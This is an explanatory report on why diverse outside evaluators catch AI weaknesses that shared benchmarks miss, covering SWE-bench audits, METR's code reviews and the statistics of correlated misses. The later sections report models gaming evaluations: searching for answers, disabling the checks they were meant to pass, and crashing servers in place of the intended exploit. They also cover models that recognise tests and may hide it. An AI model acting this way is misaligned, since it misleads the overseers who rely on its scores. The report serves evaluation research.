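# Independent and diverse evaluators of AI models as a check on what shared benchmarks miss

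## What do benchmarks miss, and who else tests AI models?

AI developers measure their models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules, and the scores let people compare models. Most large developers report results on the same few public benchmarks, so a weakness that those tests cannot detect may go unnoticed at every company. One proposed remedy is to have many outside evaluators test the same models in different ways. Outside evaluators are people or organizations that are not part of the company that made the model. Government institutes, nonprofits, commercial firms, university groups and freelance hackers already do some of this work.

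### How a benchmark produces a score

SWE-bench, a coding benchmark that Princeton researchers released in 2023, is a useful example because so much has gone wrong with it. Its tasks come from real bugs that programmers reported and later fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the bug report and the project's code from before the fix, and it has to write a change that fixes the bug. Two sets of automated tests then run on the changed code. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Tests in the second set already passed and should still pass, which shows that the change didn't break nearby code. The model sees neither set. It solves a task only if every test passes, and its score is the percentage of tasks it solves.

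An evaluation harness is software that runs a model through test tasks and records the results. Evaluators need one because they have to run the tests hundreds of times, in the same way, for each model. The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's model-testing body, wrote a harness called Inspect and made it open source so that other evaluators could use it.

Code is easy to mark automatically because a computer can run it. For open-ended written answers, many evaluators use an AI grader, a model that scores another model's answers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how subject experts there write a rubric, the grader marks answers against it, and staff calibrate the grader using human experts' scores. Both methods measure only what the test authors thought of and could have a machine mark.

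A small job from stdlib, a large open-source JavaScript library, shows what benchmarks can miss. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave the job to an agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent had to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text, counting characters as a reader sees them. Given "hello", a start of 0 and an end of 3, the function should return "hel". A family emoji looks like one character, but a computer stores it as several joined together, so a careless function would split it. The programmer who originally did the job left 26 tests, covering empty texts, negative positions, emoji in several skin tones, and words in Hindi and Chinese. The agent's function passed all 26, so a benchmark would record the task as solved.

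A METR reviewer then read the work as a project maintainer would when deciding whether to accept a change. Of the five things the reviewer checked, only core functionality was in order, as the function behaved the way the human's did. The agent had not written adequate tests of its own, its documentation fell short of the project's standard, and its formatting broke the project's rules. The code was also wordier than necessary because the agent had added redundant type checks and had not used the library's existing character-counting function. The reviewer estimated that fixing these problems would take 15 minutes.

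Fifteen minutes is not much, and METR notes that many software projects are less strict than this one. Still, passing the tests did not mean that the project could use the code as it stood. METR (2026) also asked maintainers of three other projects to review such code, and they would have rejected roughly half of what had passed the tests.

### Shared blind spots

A shared blind spot is a weakness missed by everyone who relies on the same tests or methods, whereas a gap in one developer's own tests would mislead only that developer. The coding benchmark SWE-bench is the clearest example of a shared blind spot. In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers had screened for faults. Developers began reporting their scores on it whenever they released a leading model. According to the news site The Decoder, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and many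 Chinese developers competed on it for small leads. This gave each of them a reason to tune models to the tests, which did not credit readable code or good documentation.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that one of OpenAI's own models had failed to solve consistently. They found serious faults in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of them. For one task, the tests imported a function named get_annotation, which the description never mentioned, so a model that fixed the problem but gave the function another name failed. That is about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, even if the 362 unaudited tasks had no faults. Epoch AI, an outside research group, had estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark was faulty.

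The audit also found that models had seen some of the benchmark's material in training. OpenAI had a model question its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. All three could reproduce the official fix, or exact details of the description, for at least some tasks. SWE-bench draws on public code that many developers train on. Comparing the companies' scores could hardly have exposed the problem, because it affected all three models.

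OpenAI advised everyone to move to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the company Scale AI. The best pass rate on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of these tasks were also broken, and withdrew its advice. Some faults made correct work fail. But for 9.4% of the benchmark, the problem human reviewers named most often was thin test coverage, so an incomplete fix could pass.

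Coding may be the best-documented case only because outsiders can inspect the tasks. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, many leading models now score so highly on routine cybersecurity tests that neither the companies nor outside evaluators can measure their abilities properly. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that "there is a crisis in benchmarking" and suggested that if everyone scores 95%, companies may be training on the benchmark.

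### Who tests from outside

*In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (Longpre, 2025) gave the usual argument for having people outside the company test its models. Developers' own teams have expertise and deep access, but Longpre estimated that about a billion people were using these systems in tens of languages, and the teams probably lacked fluent speakers of some of those languages. Much of what outside evaluators do is red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave to find its weaknesses.

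Government institutes use the widest range of methods. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, runs automated question sets and agent evaluations, in which a model with tools works through a long task such as finding a "flag" hidden in a computer system. It also brings in experts to red-team models and runs human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with AI help and with ordinary tools such as internet search. The institute planned to start with automated tests, which take a few days, and to follow up worrying results with manual testing, which can take several weeks. One weakness, which the institute itself raised as an open question, is that an automated test may miss a problem and so never trigger the manual testing.

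UK AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, and the two agreed early on to test jointly. Both belong to an international network of government institutes that began in November 2024 and has run joint testing exercises. Government testers can draw on national security information that other evaluators lack, but they still need the companies' consent. In September, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to UK AISI.

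Research organisations, most of them nonprofits, tend to specialise. METR measures the length of the tasks AI agents can finish on their own, and it red-teams the systems companies use to monitor their internal agents. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers. Its *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that covered strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. SecureBio works on biological risks. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review in which Transluce, a nonprofit lab, will assess how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward gaming.

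Commercial firms also test models for developers, who are their clients or partners. Irregular, called Pattern Labs until 2025, tests what models can do in offensive cybersecurity. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named the firm as one of its outside testers, along with METR, Apollo Research and the American and British institutes. More recently, the consultancy Accenture agreed to evaluate Anthropic's models (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will red-team the models, test their safeguards and assess their alignment, drawing on Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI.

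Academic groups write new benchmarks, such as SWE-bench, and publish attacks and audits. They usually work on the versions of a model that anyone can use. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), most third-party assessments rely on public information and public products. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that even evaluators invited by the companies have mostly worked through external interfaces. In autumn 2026, however, some companies began to accept embedded evaluators, who get access inside the company similar to an employee's.

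OpenAI and Anthropic both offer bounties, cash rewards that anyone can seek by reporting a qualifying flaw. Public contests, such as those run by the security company Gray Swan, pay entrants who get models to break their rules. These people have no common method, which Longpre sees as the appeal, since a lawyer or a doctor on the other side of the world may try something that no tester at the company would think of.

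### Two senses of independence

An evaluator is usually called independent if it can choose its methods, draw its conclusions and publish without pressure from the developer. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic asks that evaluators hold no equity in the developer and do not depend on it for money. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, and they want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor. Two evaluators could meet all these conditions and still run the same test on the same model. To find what others miss, evaluators need independence from each other, which is the degree to which their misses are unrelated. When two evaluators' misses are unrelated, one tends to catch what the other overlooks.

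The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, is independent of the companies but not very independent of other testers. It runs a public dashboard of model scores that no developer controls. But when developers began to move from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-Bench Pro, the dashboard did too, as CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains, so it included the new benchmark's broken tasks. Agreement between a developer's score and the dashboard's would not have revealed those faults, because they affected both scores.

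Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of AI models, examines OpenAI's models under an agreement of November 2026. There is no obvious reason why it should overlook the same things as a set of coding tests, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) remarked that the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

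Independence is usually a matter of degree. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic itself has said pooled or government funding would be better. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the nonprofit METR reached its own conclusions and shared the main ones freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. An evaluator too close to the company may soften or withhold its report of a weakness, and evaluators too close to each other may all miss it.

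The claim here is that different evaluators, using different methods, find weaknesses that the common benchmarks miss. Anthropic endorsed a similar view after it and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, writing that "no single research team can explore the full space of productive evaluation ideas alone" (quoted in VentureBeat). The AI Security Institute also expects outside tests to give a fuller picture of a model than its developer may get alone.

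On the coding benchmarks, engineers who read the code and the tasks found problems that the automated scores did not show, so a change of method clearly helps. It is less clear that the engineers had to be outsiders. METR's reviewer was one, but OpenAI, a developer, organised the audits of both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, and Epoch AI, an outsider, had judged SWE-bench Verified fairly sound. OpenAI, however, had little to lose by publishing. The Decoder pointed out that a contaminated benchmark can make a company's rivals look better, which gives the company a motive to discredit it. A developer has much less reason to look for or publicise weaknesses in its own model, so the argument for outside evaluators is strongest for finding those weaknesses.

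## When does a second evaluator find something new?

A second evaluator is worth having if it catches weaknesses that the first one missed. Software engineers worked out the mathematics of this in the 1980s while trying to make safety-critical programs more reliable. In their approach, called N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions at once and uses the majority answer. Airbus used two versions in the system that controls the A310's wing slats and flaps. If the two programs disagree by more than a set amount, the system disconnects and backup procedures take over.

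*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains why two programs tend to fail on the same inputs even if the teams that wrote them never communicate. Some inputs are harder to handle than others. Landing an aircraft in turbulent wind shear, for instance, is harder than flying level in calm weather. If one flight-control program fails on an input, the input was probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail on it too. Engineers had hoped that the failure rates would multiply, so that two programs that each fail on one input in a thousand would fail together on only one in a million. Nobody should count on this, because the calculation assumes that the failures are unrelated.

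Eckhardt and Lee had assumed that every team works in the same way. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended their model to teams that use different methods, so a problem that is hard for one team may be easy for another. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applied the extended model to people looking for faults in a single program, which is close to what evaluators do with an AI model.

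### The covariance formula

Suppose an AI model has several weaknesses and two teams look for them, one using method A and the other method B. For each weakness, method A has a miss probability a, the chance that a team using it overlooks the weakness, and method B has a miss probability b. Both vary from one weakness to the next. For example, a set of coding tasks is likely to reveal that a model can't write a working loop but has almost no chance of revealing that it flatters its users.

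If two teams work separately and have chances a and b of missing a particular weakness, the chance that both miss it is a·b. For example, if a is 0.7 and b is 0.1, the chance is 0.07. The chance that both miss a weakness picked at random is E[a·b], where E[ ] means the average over all the weaknesses.

It is tempting to skip this and just multiply the two average miss rates, which gives E[a]·E[b]. The difference between the two answers is the covariance of a and b, a measure of whether they rise and fall together. By definition it is the average of (a − E[a])·(b − E[b]). Multiplying out the brackets and averaging gives E[a·b] − E[a]·E[b] − E[a]·E[b] + E[a]·E[b]. Two of the terms cancel, so

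Cov(a,b) = E[a·b] − E[a]·E[b]

and therefore

E[a·b] = E[a]·E[b] + Cov(a,b).

If two teams' misses are unrelated, their joint miss rate is the product E[a]·E[b]. The joint rate is higher than this if weaknesses that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B (positive covariance), and lower if they tend to be easy for B (negative covariance).

When both teams use method A, b equals a, and the covariance becomes the variance of a, which cannot be negative. It is zero only if every weakness is equally hard for the method to find, and Littlewood and colleagues doubt that any real method is like that. Repeating a method therefore has diminishing returns, with the second round finding less than one would predict from the two average miss rates.

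Multiplying a by b for a single weakness is correct only if the teams' results on that weakness are independent. If the teams share notes or run their tests on the same faulty software, both will miss the weakness more often than the formula predicts.

### One hundred weaknesses

Suppose a model has 100 weaknesses, half of them easy for method A to find and half hard. A misses each easy one with probability 0.1 and each hard one with probability 0.7. On average, one team using A misses 5 easy weaknesses and 35 hard ones, 40 in total.

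If a second team's misses were unrelated to the first's, it would miss 40% of those 40 weaknesses, leaving 16. But method A is bad at finding 35 of the 40. If the second team also uses A, it misses 70% of those 35 and 10% of the other 5, leaving 25. In the formula, E[a]·E[a] is 0.16 and the variance of a is 0.09, which add up to 0.25.

Now suppose the second team uses method B, which misses A's easy half with probability 0.7 and A's hard half with probability 0.1. On its own, B also misses 40. After a team using A, it misses 3.5 of the 35 left in the hard half and 3.5 of the 5 left in the easy half, for a total of 7. The covariance is −0.09. Doing better with method A alone would take six teams, because five would still leave about 8.

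Littlewood and colleagues proved that this holds in general. If two rounds of A would do as well as two rounds of B, one round of each does better than two rounds of either, whatever the covariance, unless exactly the same things are hard for both methods. With several such methods, it is best to spread the effort among them as evenly as possible.

The rule holds only when the methods are about equally good. If B missed 90% of A's easy half and 70% of A's hard half, its covariance with A would still be negative, at −0.03, but A and B together would leave 29 weaknesses unfound, while two teams using A would leave 25. So a different evaluator can be a worse choice than a second competent one of the same kind.

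Counting weaknesses also treats them as equally important, but some rarely cause trouble. A method can be good at finding faults of that kind. Littlewood and colleagues showed that their results still hold if each fault is weighted by how often it makes the program fail, but the best pair of methods may change.

### Weaknesses that neither method can see

Suppose there are ten more weaknesses, beyond the hundred, that neither A nor B can detect, so a and b are both 1 for these ten. One team using A now misses 50 out of 110. Two teams using A miss 35, and one team using A and another using B together miss 17. The number missed never falls below ten, however many more teams use A or B.

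The covariance does not reveal this, because across all 110 weaknesses it is still negative, at about −0.05, so A and B still look like a well-chosen pair. Only a method that can find some of the extra ten will help with these, and it need not be good at anything else. Suppose method C finds one in ten of the original hundred and half of the extra ten. By itself, C finds only 15 of the 110 weaknesses. Adding a team that uses C after A and B reduces the number missed from 17 to about 11, while adding another team that uses A would reduce it only to about 13.

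If a model does something dangerous once in a million conversations, a test of a thousand conversations will miss it 99.9% of the time. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how common a harm must be for a clean benchmark result to be good evidence that a model is safe. Ruling out a harm that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many trials. Kaur audited eight sets of evaluations and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Ten outside teams running similar tests of that size would narrow the gap by only one order of magnitude.

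### Estimating how much remains

In practice, nobody knows the total number of weaknesses. Biologists have a similar problem when they count the fish in a lake, and they solve it with capture–recapture. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and later catch a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about a quarter of all the fish. The estimated total is the size of the first batch times the size of the second, divided by the number of marked fish in the second.

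Evaluators can do the same with two lists of weaknesses, counting a weakness on both lists as a recapture. In the example, each team finds 60 of the original 100 weaknesses. Two teams using A will have 45 in common, mostly from A's easy half, so the estimate is 60 × 60 / 45 = 80. A team using A and a team using B will have 27 in common, so the estimate is 60 × 60 / 27, or about 133. The estimate would equal the true total of 100 if the teams' misses were unrelated.

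| Two teams | Both find | At least one finds | Both miss | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 45 | 75 | 25 | 80 |
| Unrelated misses | 36 | 84 | 16 | 100 |
| A and B | 27 | 93 | 7 | 133 |

The estimate is too low when two teams tend to miss the same weaknesses, because their lists overlap too much, and too high when one tends to catch what the other misses, because their lists overlap too little. These errors could lead testers to stop when many weaknesses remain and continue when few do. The two A teams have found 75 weaknesses, and their estimate of 80 implies that only five are left when there are really 25. The A and B teams have found 93, and their estimate implies that 40 are left when there are really seven. The ten weaknesses that neither method can detect don't affect either estimate, because no team finds them.

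Software engineers have tried capture–recapture on real inspections, in which several people read a document and list its defects. Briand and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections*, found that with fewer than four inspectors no version of the method was accurate enough, and that it substantially underestimated the number of defects. We would expect underestimates if people who read the same document in much the same way tend to overlook the same things.

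### Reading code and running it

Littlewood and colleagues illustrated their theory with an experiment on railway signalling software. Psychologists had recruited 88 computer science students and taught them the principles of signalling. They trained half to check programs by reading the code and half to test programs by running them. The researchers planted eight faults in each of two programs, using real faults they had seen at signalling contractors, and recorded which faults each student found. After some exclusions, 27 checkers and 36 testers remained.

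In the second program, 81% of the checkers but only 28% of the testers missed one fault, while 15% of the checkers and 94% of the testers missed another. From these miss rates, Littlewood and colleagues calculated that two checkers would miss 25.3% of the faults, two testers 32.9%, and one of each 17.9%. The mixed pair would have missed 21.7% if the checkers' and testers' misses had been unrelated, so the covariance was negative.

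The results for the first program were less dramatic. Two checkers would miss 23.5% of its faults, two testers 28.2%, and a checker and a tester 19.9%. The mixed pair did best even though the covariance between the two methods was slightly positive. When two methods miss about as many faults on average, as these two did, a mixed pair misses fewer than two evaluators using the same method if the covariance between the methods is lower than the variance within either one.

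The type of fault explained the pattern. Four of the 16 faults involved labels that encode which way trains may travel over sections of track. The checkers missed these 70% of the time and the testers 29%. The checkers missed the other 12 faults 33% of the time and the testers 55%. Real signalling engineers also made mistakes when they checked one another's labels. Similarly, running the tests on the JavaScript function that METR's reviewer examined showed nothing wrong, but reading the code showed several problems.

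The experiment has limits. No pairs of students pooled their results, so the figures for pairs come from the formula and depend on its assumptions. The students were novices. The researchers also chose faults that either method could in principle detect, so the experiment has no equivalent of the ten invisible weaknesses. They could measure the miss rates only because they had planted the faults and knew where they all were.

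### Programs that failed together

The best-known test of whether separate teams make independent mistakes is Knight and Leveson (1986), *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students wrote 27 versions of the same program, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program reads simulated radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from one specification, which the researchers had already debugged after an earlier experiment, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. The researchers accepted each program only after it passed its own set of 200 random tests.

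Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a 28th program that they trusted. Six versions never failed, and each of the others got more than 99% of the cases right. But more than one version failed on 1,255 cases, including two on which eight versions failed. If the versions had failed independently at their measured rates, more than one would have failed on about 126 cases. The test statistic was 100.51, above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

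About half of the 45 faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in pure mathematics but sometimes wrong on a computer that rounds its numbers. When the task amounted to checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer remembered that the angle could be zero but forgot that it could be 180 degrees. Neither mistake came from the specification.

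Using programmers from two universities didn't help, because in the researchers' preliminary analysis all the shared faults involved programs from both. Experience didn't help either. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, shared several faults with other programs. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem they had found hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation well, since it suggests that the difficulty came from the problem rather than the programmers.

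Knight and Leveson limited their conclusions because they had tested only one small program, and most of the programmers had little work experience. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than engineers would calculate by assuming independence, not that it is useless. Some supporters of the technique attacked the experiment anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers complained that critics had described their work inaccurately. A later review, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini's *Modelling software design diversity*, found clear evidence that diverse versions bring some gain in reliability, but no agreement about how much.

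Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) studied faults shared by independently written programs and concluded that minor differences in the programmers' working environment would not do much to reduce them. By analogy, evaluators with different offices and employers may still miss the same problems. AI graders also make correlated errors, so two evaluators who score answers with similar models may be less independent than they appear.

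According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have begun to experiment again with N-version programming, which produces many versions of a program from one specification. They have returned to this old technique because AI has made code so easy to write.

### Ten AI models looking for the same flaws

*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent experiment from AISLE, a company that sells AI tools for finding security flaws. It tested whether ten small, cheap AI models could find 95 flaws that AISLE's own system had discovered in eight open-source projects, including OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. Each model received the relevant files but no description of the flaw, and made four separate passes. A larger model then judged whether a report had identified the same flaw, with the same cause and effect.

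Repeated passes by the same model found more flaws, with diminishing returns. On average, one pass found 68% of what four did. The best model, GPT-5.6 luna, found 65 of the 95 flaws in its four passes, while one pass each from the four leading models would find 68 on average. As the theory predicts, the mixture did better even though the other three models were weaker individually. But the margin was only three flaws, and the researchers chose the four models after seeing their results.

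The small gain fits how much the models agreed about which flaws were hard to find. When the models first wrote themselves a short briefing on the code, all ten found the same 21 flaws, 18 of them in JavaScript or PHP. All ten missed another 11, nine of them in C. Like the ten invisible weaknesses, these 11 remained unfound, even after forty passes by ten models from several companies. AISLE's own system had already found all 11. The ten models all worked inside the same simple scanning program, so a different setup may help more with these flaws than an eleventh model.

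*HoF-Bench* measures only how many of the known flaws a model finds. The models also reported many other possible flaws, and nobody checked whether these were real.

### Do evaluators who disagree find more?

Usability evaluators look for the places in a product that confuse or obstruct its users. Unlike programmers, who make the same mistakes surprisingly often even when they work separately, usability evaluators working separately report surprisingly different problems. Researchers call this the evaluator effect.

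In Jacobsen, Hertzum and John's *The evaluator effect in usability studies* (1998), four evaluators each watched the same four videotaped sessions of people using a program. Of the 93 problems they listed between them, 20% were reported by all four evaluators and 46% by only one. Because the recordings were identical, the differences came from the evaluators. *The evaluator effect* (Hertzum and Jacobsen, 2003) reviewed 11 studies and found that average agreement between two evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%. Experienced evaluators disagreed as well as novices, and they disagreed about severe problems as well as cosmetic ones.

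The usual measure of agreement is the number of problems that two evaluators both report, divided by the number that at least one of them reports. Sauro, in *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?*, collected 33 results and found a median of 27%. The median was 59% when the evaluators had watched the same users. In the hundred-weakness example, two teams using method A agree on 60% by this measure, and a team using A and a team using B agree on 29%. The similarity to Sauro's medians proves little, because low agreement may mean that the evaluators see different real problems, that each overlooks most of what is there, or that they report things that aren't problems.

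The fourth Comparative Usability Evaluation, CUE-4, best separates these explanations. The usability expert Rolf Molich began the series in 1998 with a study in which four teams found 162 problems in a calendar program, only one of which was on all four lists. For CUE-4, Molich and Robin Jeffries persuaded 17 professional teams to evaluate the website of the Hotel Pennsylvania in New York. Nine teams watched people try to use the site, and the other eight had expert reviewers look for problems. The organisers counted 340 different problems. Only one team reported each of 205 of them (60%), and the organisers classed 61 of those 205 as serious or critical.

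Some of that 60% depends on how one counts. In *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces versus Usability Testing*, Lauesen and Musgrove (2005) regrouped about 600 reports from the same teams. If one team complained of black text on a dark green background and another complained of similar text on a different screen, they counted one problem, because a careful developer would fix both. This left 145 distinct problems, of which only 54 (37%) came from a single team. The organisers had also told the teams to report no more than 50 problems each, and seven teams stopped at 49 or 50. Any problem a team left out to stay within the limit would be counted as one it missed.

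Some of the 54 problems may have been false alarms. Lauesen and Musgrove regard a problem found in a user test as true in the sense that at least one user ran into it, while a problem reported by a reviewer is only a suspicion. The nine teams that tested with users reported 24 of the problems, and the eight teams of reviewers reported 30. If the reviewers had reported unique problems at the same rate as the testers, they would have reported about 21. By this rough estimate, about nine of the 54 may have been false alarms, though chance could explain an excess this small.

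Lauesen and Musgrove looked at the whole list too. The reviewers had reported 34 problems that no testing team reported, which might look like false alarms, and had missed 39 that the testers did report. Lauesen and Musgrove calculated how often such splits would occur if both kinds of team were equally good at detecting any given problem, so that each report was equally likely to come from any of the 17 teams. If five teams report a problem, chance alone will make four of them testers and one a reviewer about 16% of the time. The splits in the data were close to what chance would produce, with no significant difference between the methods. So most of the disagreement in CUE-4 seems to have arisen because each team found only some of the real problems. The teams were experienced professionals who could try out a finished website, and Lauesen and Musgrove expect reviewers to raise far more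 false alarms about an early mock-up.

An evaluator can find a problem that is real but unimportant. When Lauesen and Musgrove kept only the reports that described a user failing at a task, 20 of the problems reported by a single team came from reviewers and 11 from testers, a difference that would seldom arise by chance. They suspect that reviewers overrate the seriousness of what they find. In *What you get is what you see* (Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen, 2014), 19 experienced professionals analysed recorded sessions, with nine analysing one set and ten another. Each reported about a third of the problems their group found, and 40% to 50% of those that anyone in the group called serious or critical. But among the problems that several people reported, one person rated 24% to 30% as critical while another rated them as minor.

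When a second evaluator finds something new, somebody has to decide whether it is real, whether it is already on the list under another name, and whether it matters. In a simulation from the dissertation *Usability Problem Description and the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing*, adding a second evaluator raised the number of severe problems found by 34%. In the hundred-weakness example, the second team raises the total by 25% if it uses method A and by 55% if it uses method B.

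Skipping the checking also distorts the estimate of how many weaknesses remain. Suppose each of the two A teams reports 20 false alarms on top of its 60 real weaknesses, and no false alarm appears on both lists. Capture–recapture then estimates a total of 80 × 80 / 45, or about 142 weaknesses. Without the false alarms it estimated 80, and the true total is 100. The estimate also rises when two teams describe the same weakness in different words and nobody matches the reports, because the overlap then looks smaller than it is. So someone has to reproduce the findings of two evaluators of an AI model and match them up before a low overlap can be taken as evidence that the second evaluator found something new.

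## What have institutes, nonprofits and academics found that benchmarks missed?

The most informative findings from outside evaluators are those that readers can compare with an ordinary benchmark score for the same model or the same work. The most direct comparisons are about code.

### Code that passed the tests

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent on 18 programming tasks, including a JavaScript function for cutting up text. Fifteen came from stdlib and three from Hypothesis, a large Python library. Human programmers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours for each task, and 1.3 hours on average. The agent never saw the tests those programmers had written, and its work passed all of them 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points because the sample was so small.

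METR then chose one attempt per job at random and read 15 of them as a project maintainer would. None was fit to merge without further work, and each had at least three of the five kinds of fault METR looked for.

Eleven of the 15 attempts also failed the tests, so a benchmark would have rejected them too. Only the other four show what the tests missed. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three fell short on documentation and three on formatting. One did not do its main job correctly, although it had passed every test. METR estimated that a programmer would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of these four, about a third of the time the original jobs had taken. Documentation and formatting faults were about as common in the code that passed as in the code that failed, so passing the tests indicated almost nothing about those faults.

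METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) addressed two weaknesses of that comparison, its small size and its use of METR's own staff as reviewers. This time METR paid four programmers who maintain scikit-learn, Sphinx or pytest, three of the 12 projects behind SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's tasks. METR also gave them 47 fixes by human programmers that the projects had accepted years before, and did not tell them which changes the models had written.

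The maintainers accepted only 68% of those 47 human fixes, so some of their rejections must reflect personal judgement more than bad code. METR allowed for this by treating 68% as full marks. If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, the model scores 34/68, or 50%. On this scale the maintainers' scores were on average 24 points lower than the automated ones, compared with 35 points lower without the adjustment. Some of the rejected changes were merely wordy or ignored the project's style, while others broke code elsewhere in the project or did not fix the bug.

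METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of better work. Each had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would revise after a reviewer's comments, and better instructions might have removed many of the faults. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is from September 2025, and newer ones may have closed some of the gap. METR saw weak signs that the gap was widening, but these faded when it counted only models that had been the best of their time.

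A month earlier, OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark had found the opposite error, tests that reject good work. METR had assumed that this was rare and did a small check. Maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task on which the tests had rejected a valid fix. OpenAI had found serious faults in most of the tasks it audited, but the two results conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI's engineers asked whether a test or description was faulty, while METR's maintainers asked whether a particular change deserved to pass, and a bad change can fail a faulty test. OpenAI had also selected tasks that its model kept failing, where faulty tests would tend to be more common. The same score can therefore understate how many bugs a model can fix and overstate how much of its code a project could use.

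METR used nothing confidential in either study. The projects were public, the models were on sale, and any developer could have hired the same maintainers. Anthropic and OpenAI had customers who read this code every day, so they presumably already knew that it often needed tidying. METR's contribution was to measure the problem on a widely quoted benchmark.

### Models that cheated

A model can also pass a test in a way the test's author did not intend. The score shows only whether the model succeeded, but the transcript contains every step it took. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's CAISI, built an AI tool that searches transcripts of the centre's past evaluations for such cases, and they published the results in late 2025.

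Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the task works in practice. On Cybench, a public set of hacking puzzles, some models searched the internet for answers or walkthroughs. On SWE-bench Verified, some looked up or installed a newer version of the project's code, and others disabled the checks they were supposed to satisfy. In CVE-Bench, an internal CAISI benchmark, a model is supposed to exploit a specific flaw in a server. Some models instead crashed the server with a generic denial-of-service attack, and the automatic grader accepted this.

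Cheating produced a successful result in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, about 0.3% on SWE-bench Verified and 4.8% on CVE-Bench, the centre's own private test. If these lower bounds are close to the true rates, cheating hardly affected scores on the two public benchmarks, but on CVE-Bench it produced more successes that didn't show the skill being tested. So an outsider's benchmark can be easier to cheat on than public ones, perhaps because fewer people have tried to break it. Hamin and Edelman found the cheating by reading transcripts, which would have worked equally well for a developer.

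METR had met the same problem in its 2025 comparison, where the agent sometimes found the human programmer's solution on the code-sharing site GitHub and METR had to discard those runs. Before the release of GPT-5 that summer, METR also had an AI model review GPT-5's reasoning, the text that the model writes to itself before it answers. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI does not show users the full reasoning, so the review depended on METR's access to it. OpenAI already knew that models could cheat, and had published its own research in March 2025 on models that game their tests.

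### Models that recognised the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it does in ordinary use. If so, a good honesty score is weak evidence that the model is honest with ordinary users. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites several studies in which leading models could tell tests from real use reasonably well. Apollo Research (2026) expects this awareness to become harder to detect, because more capable models should be better at hiding what they have noticed.

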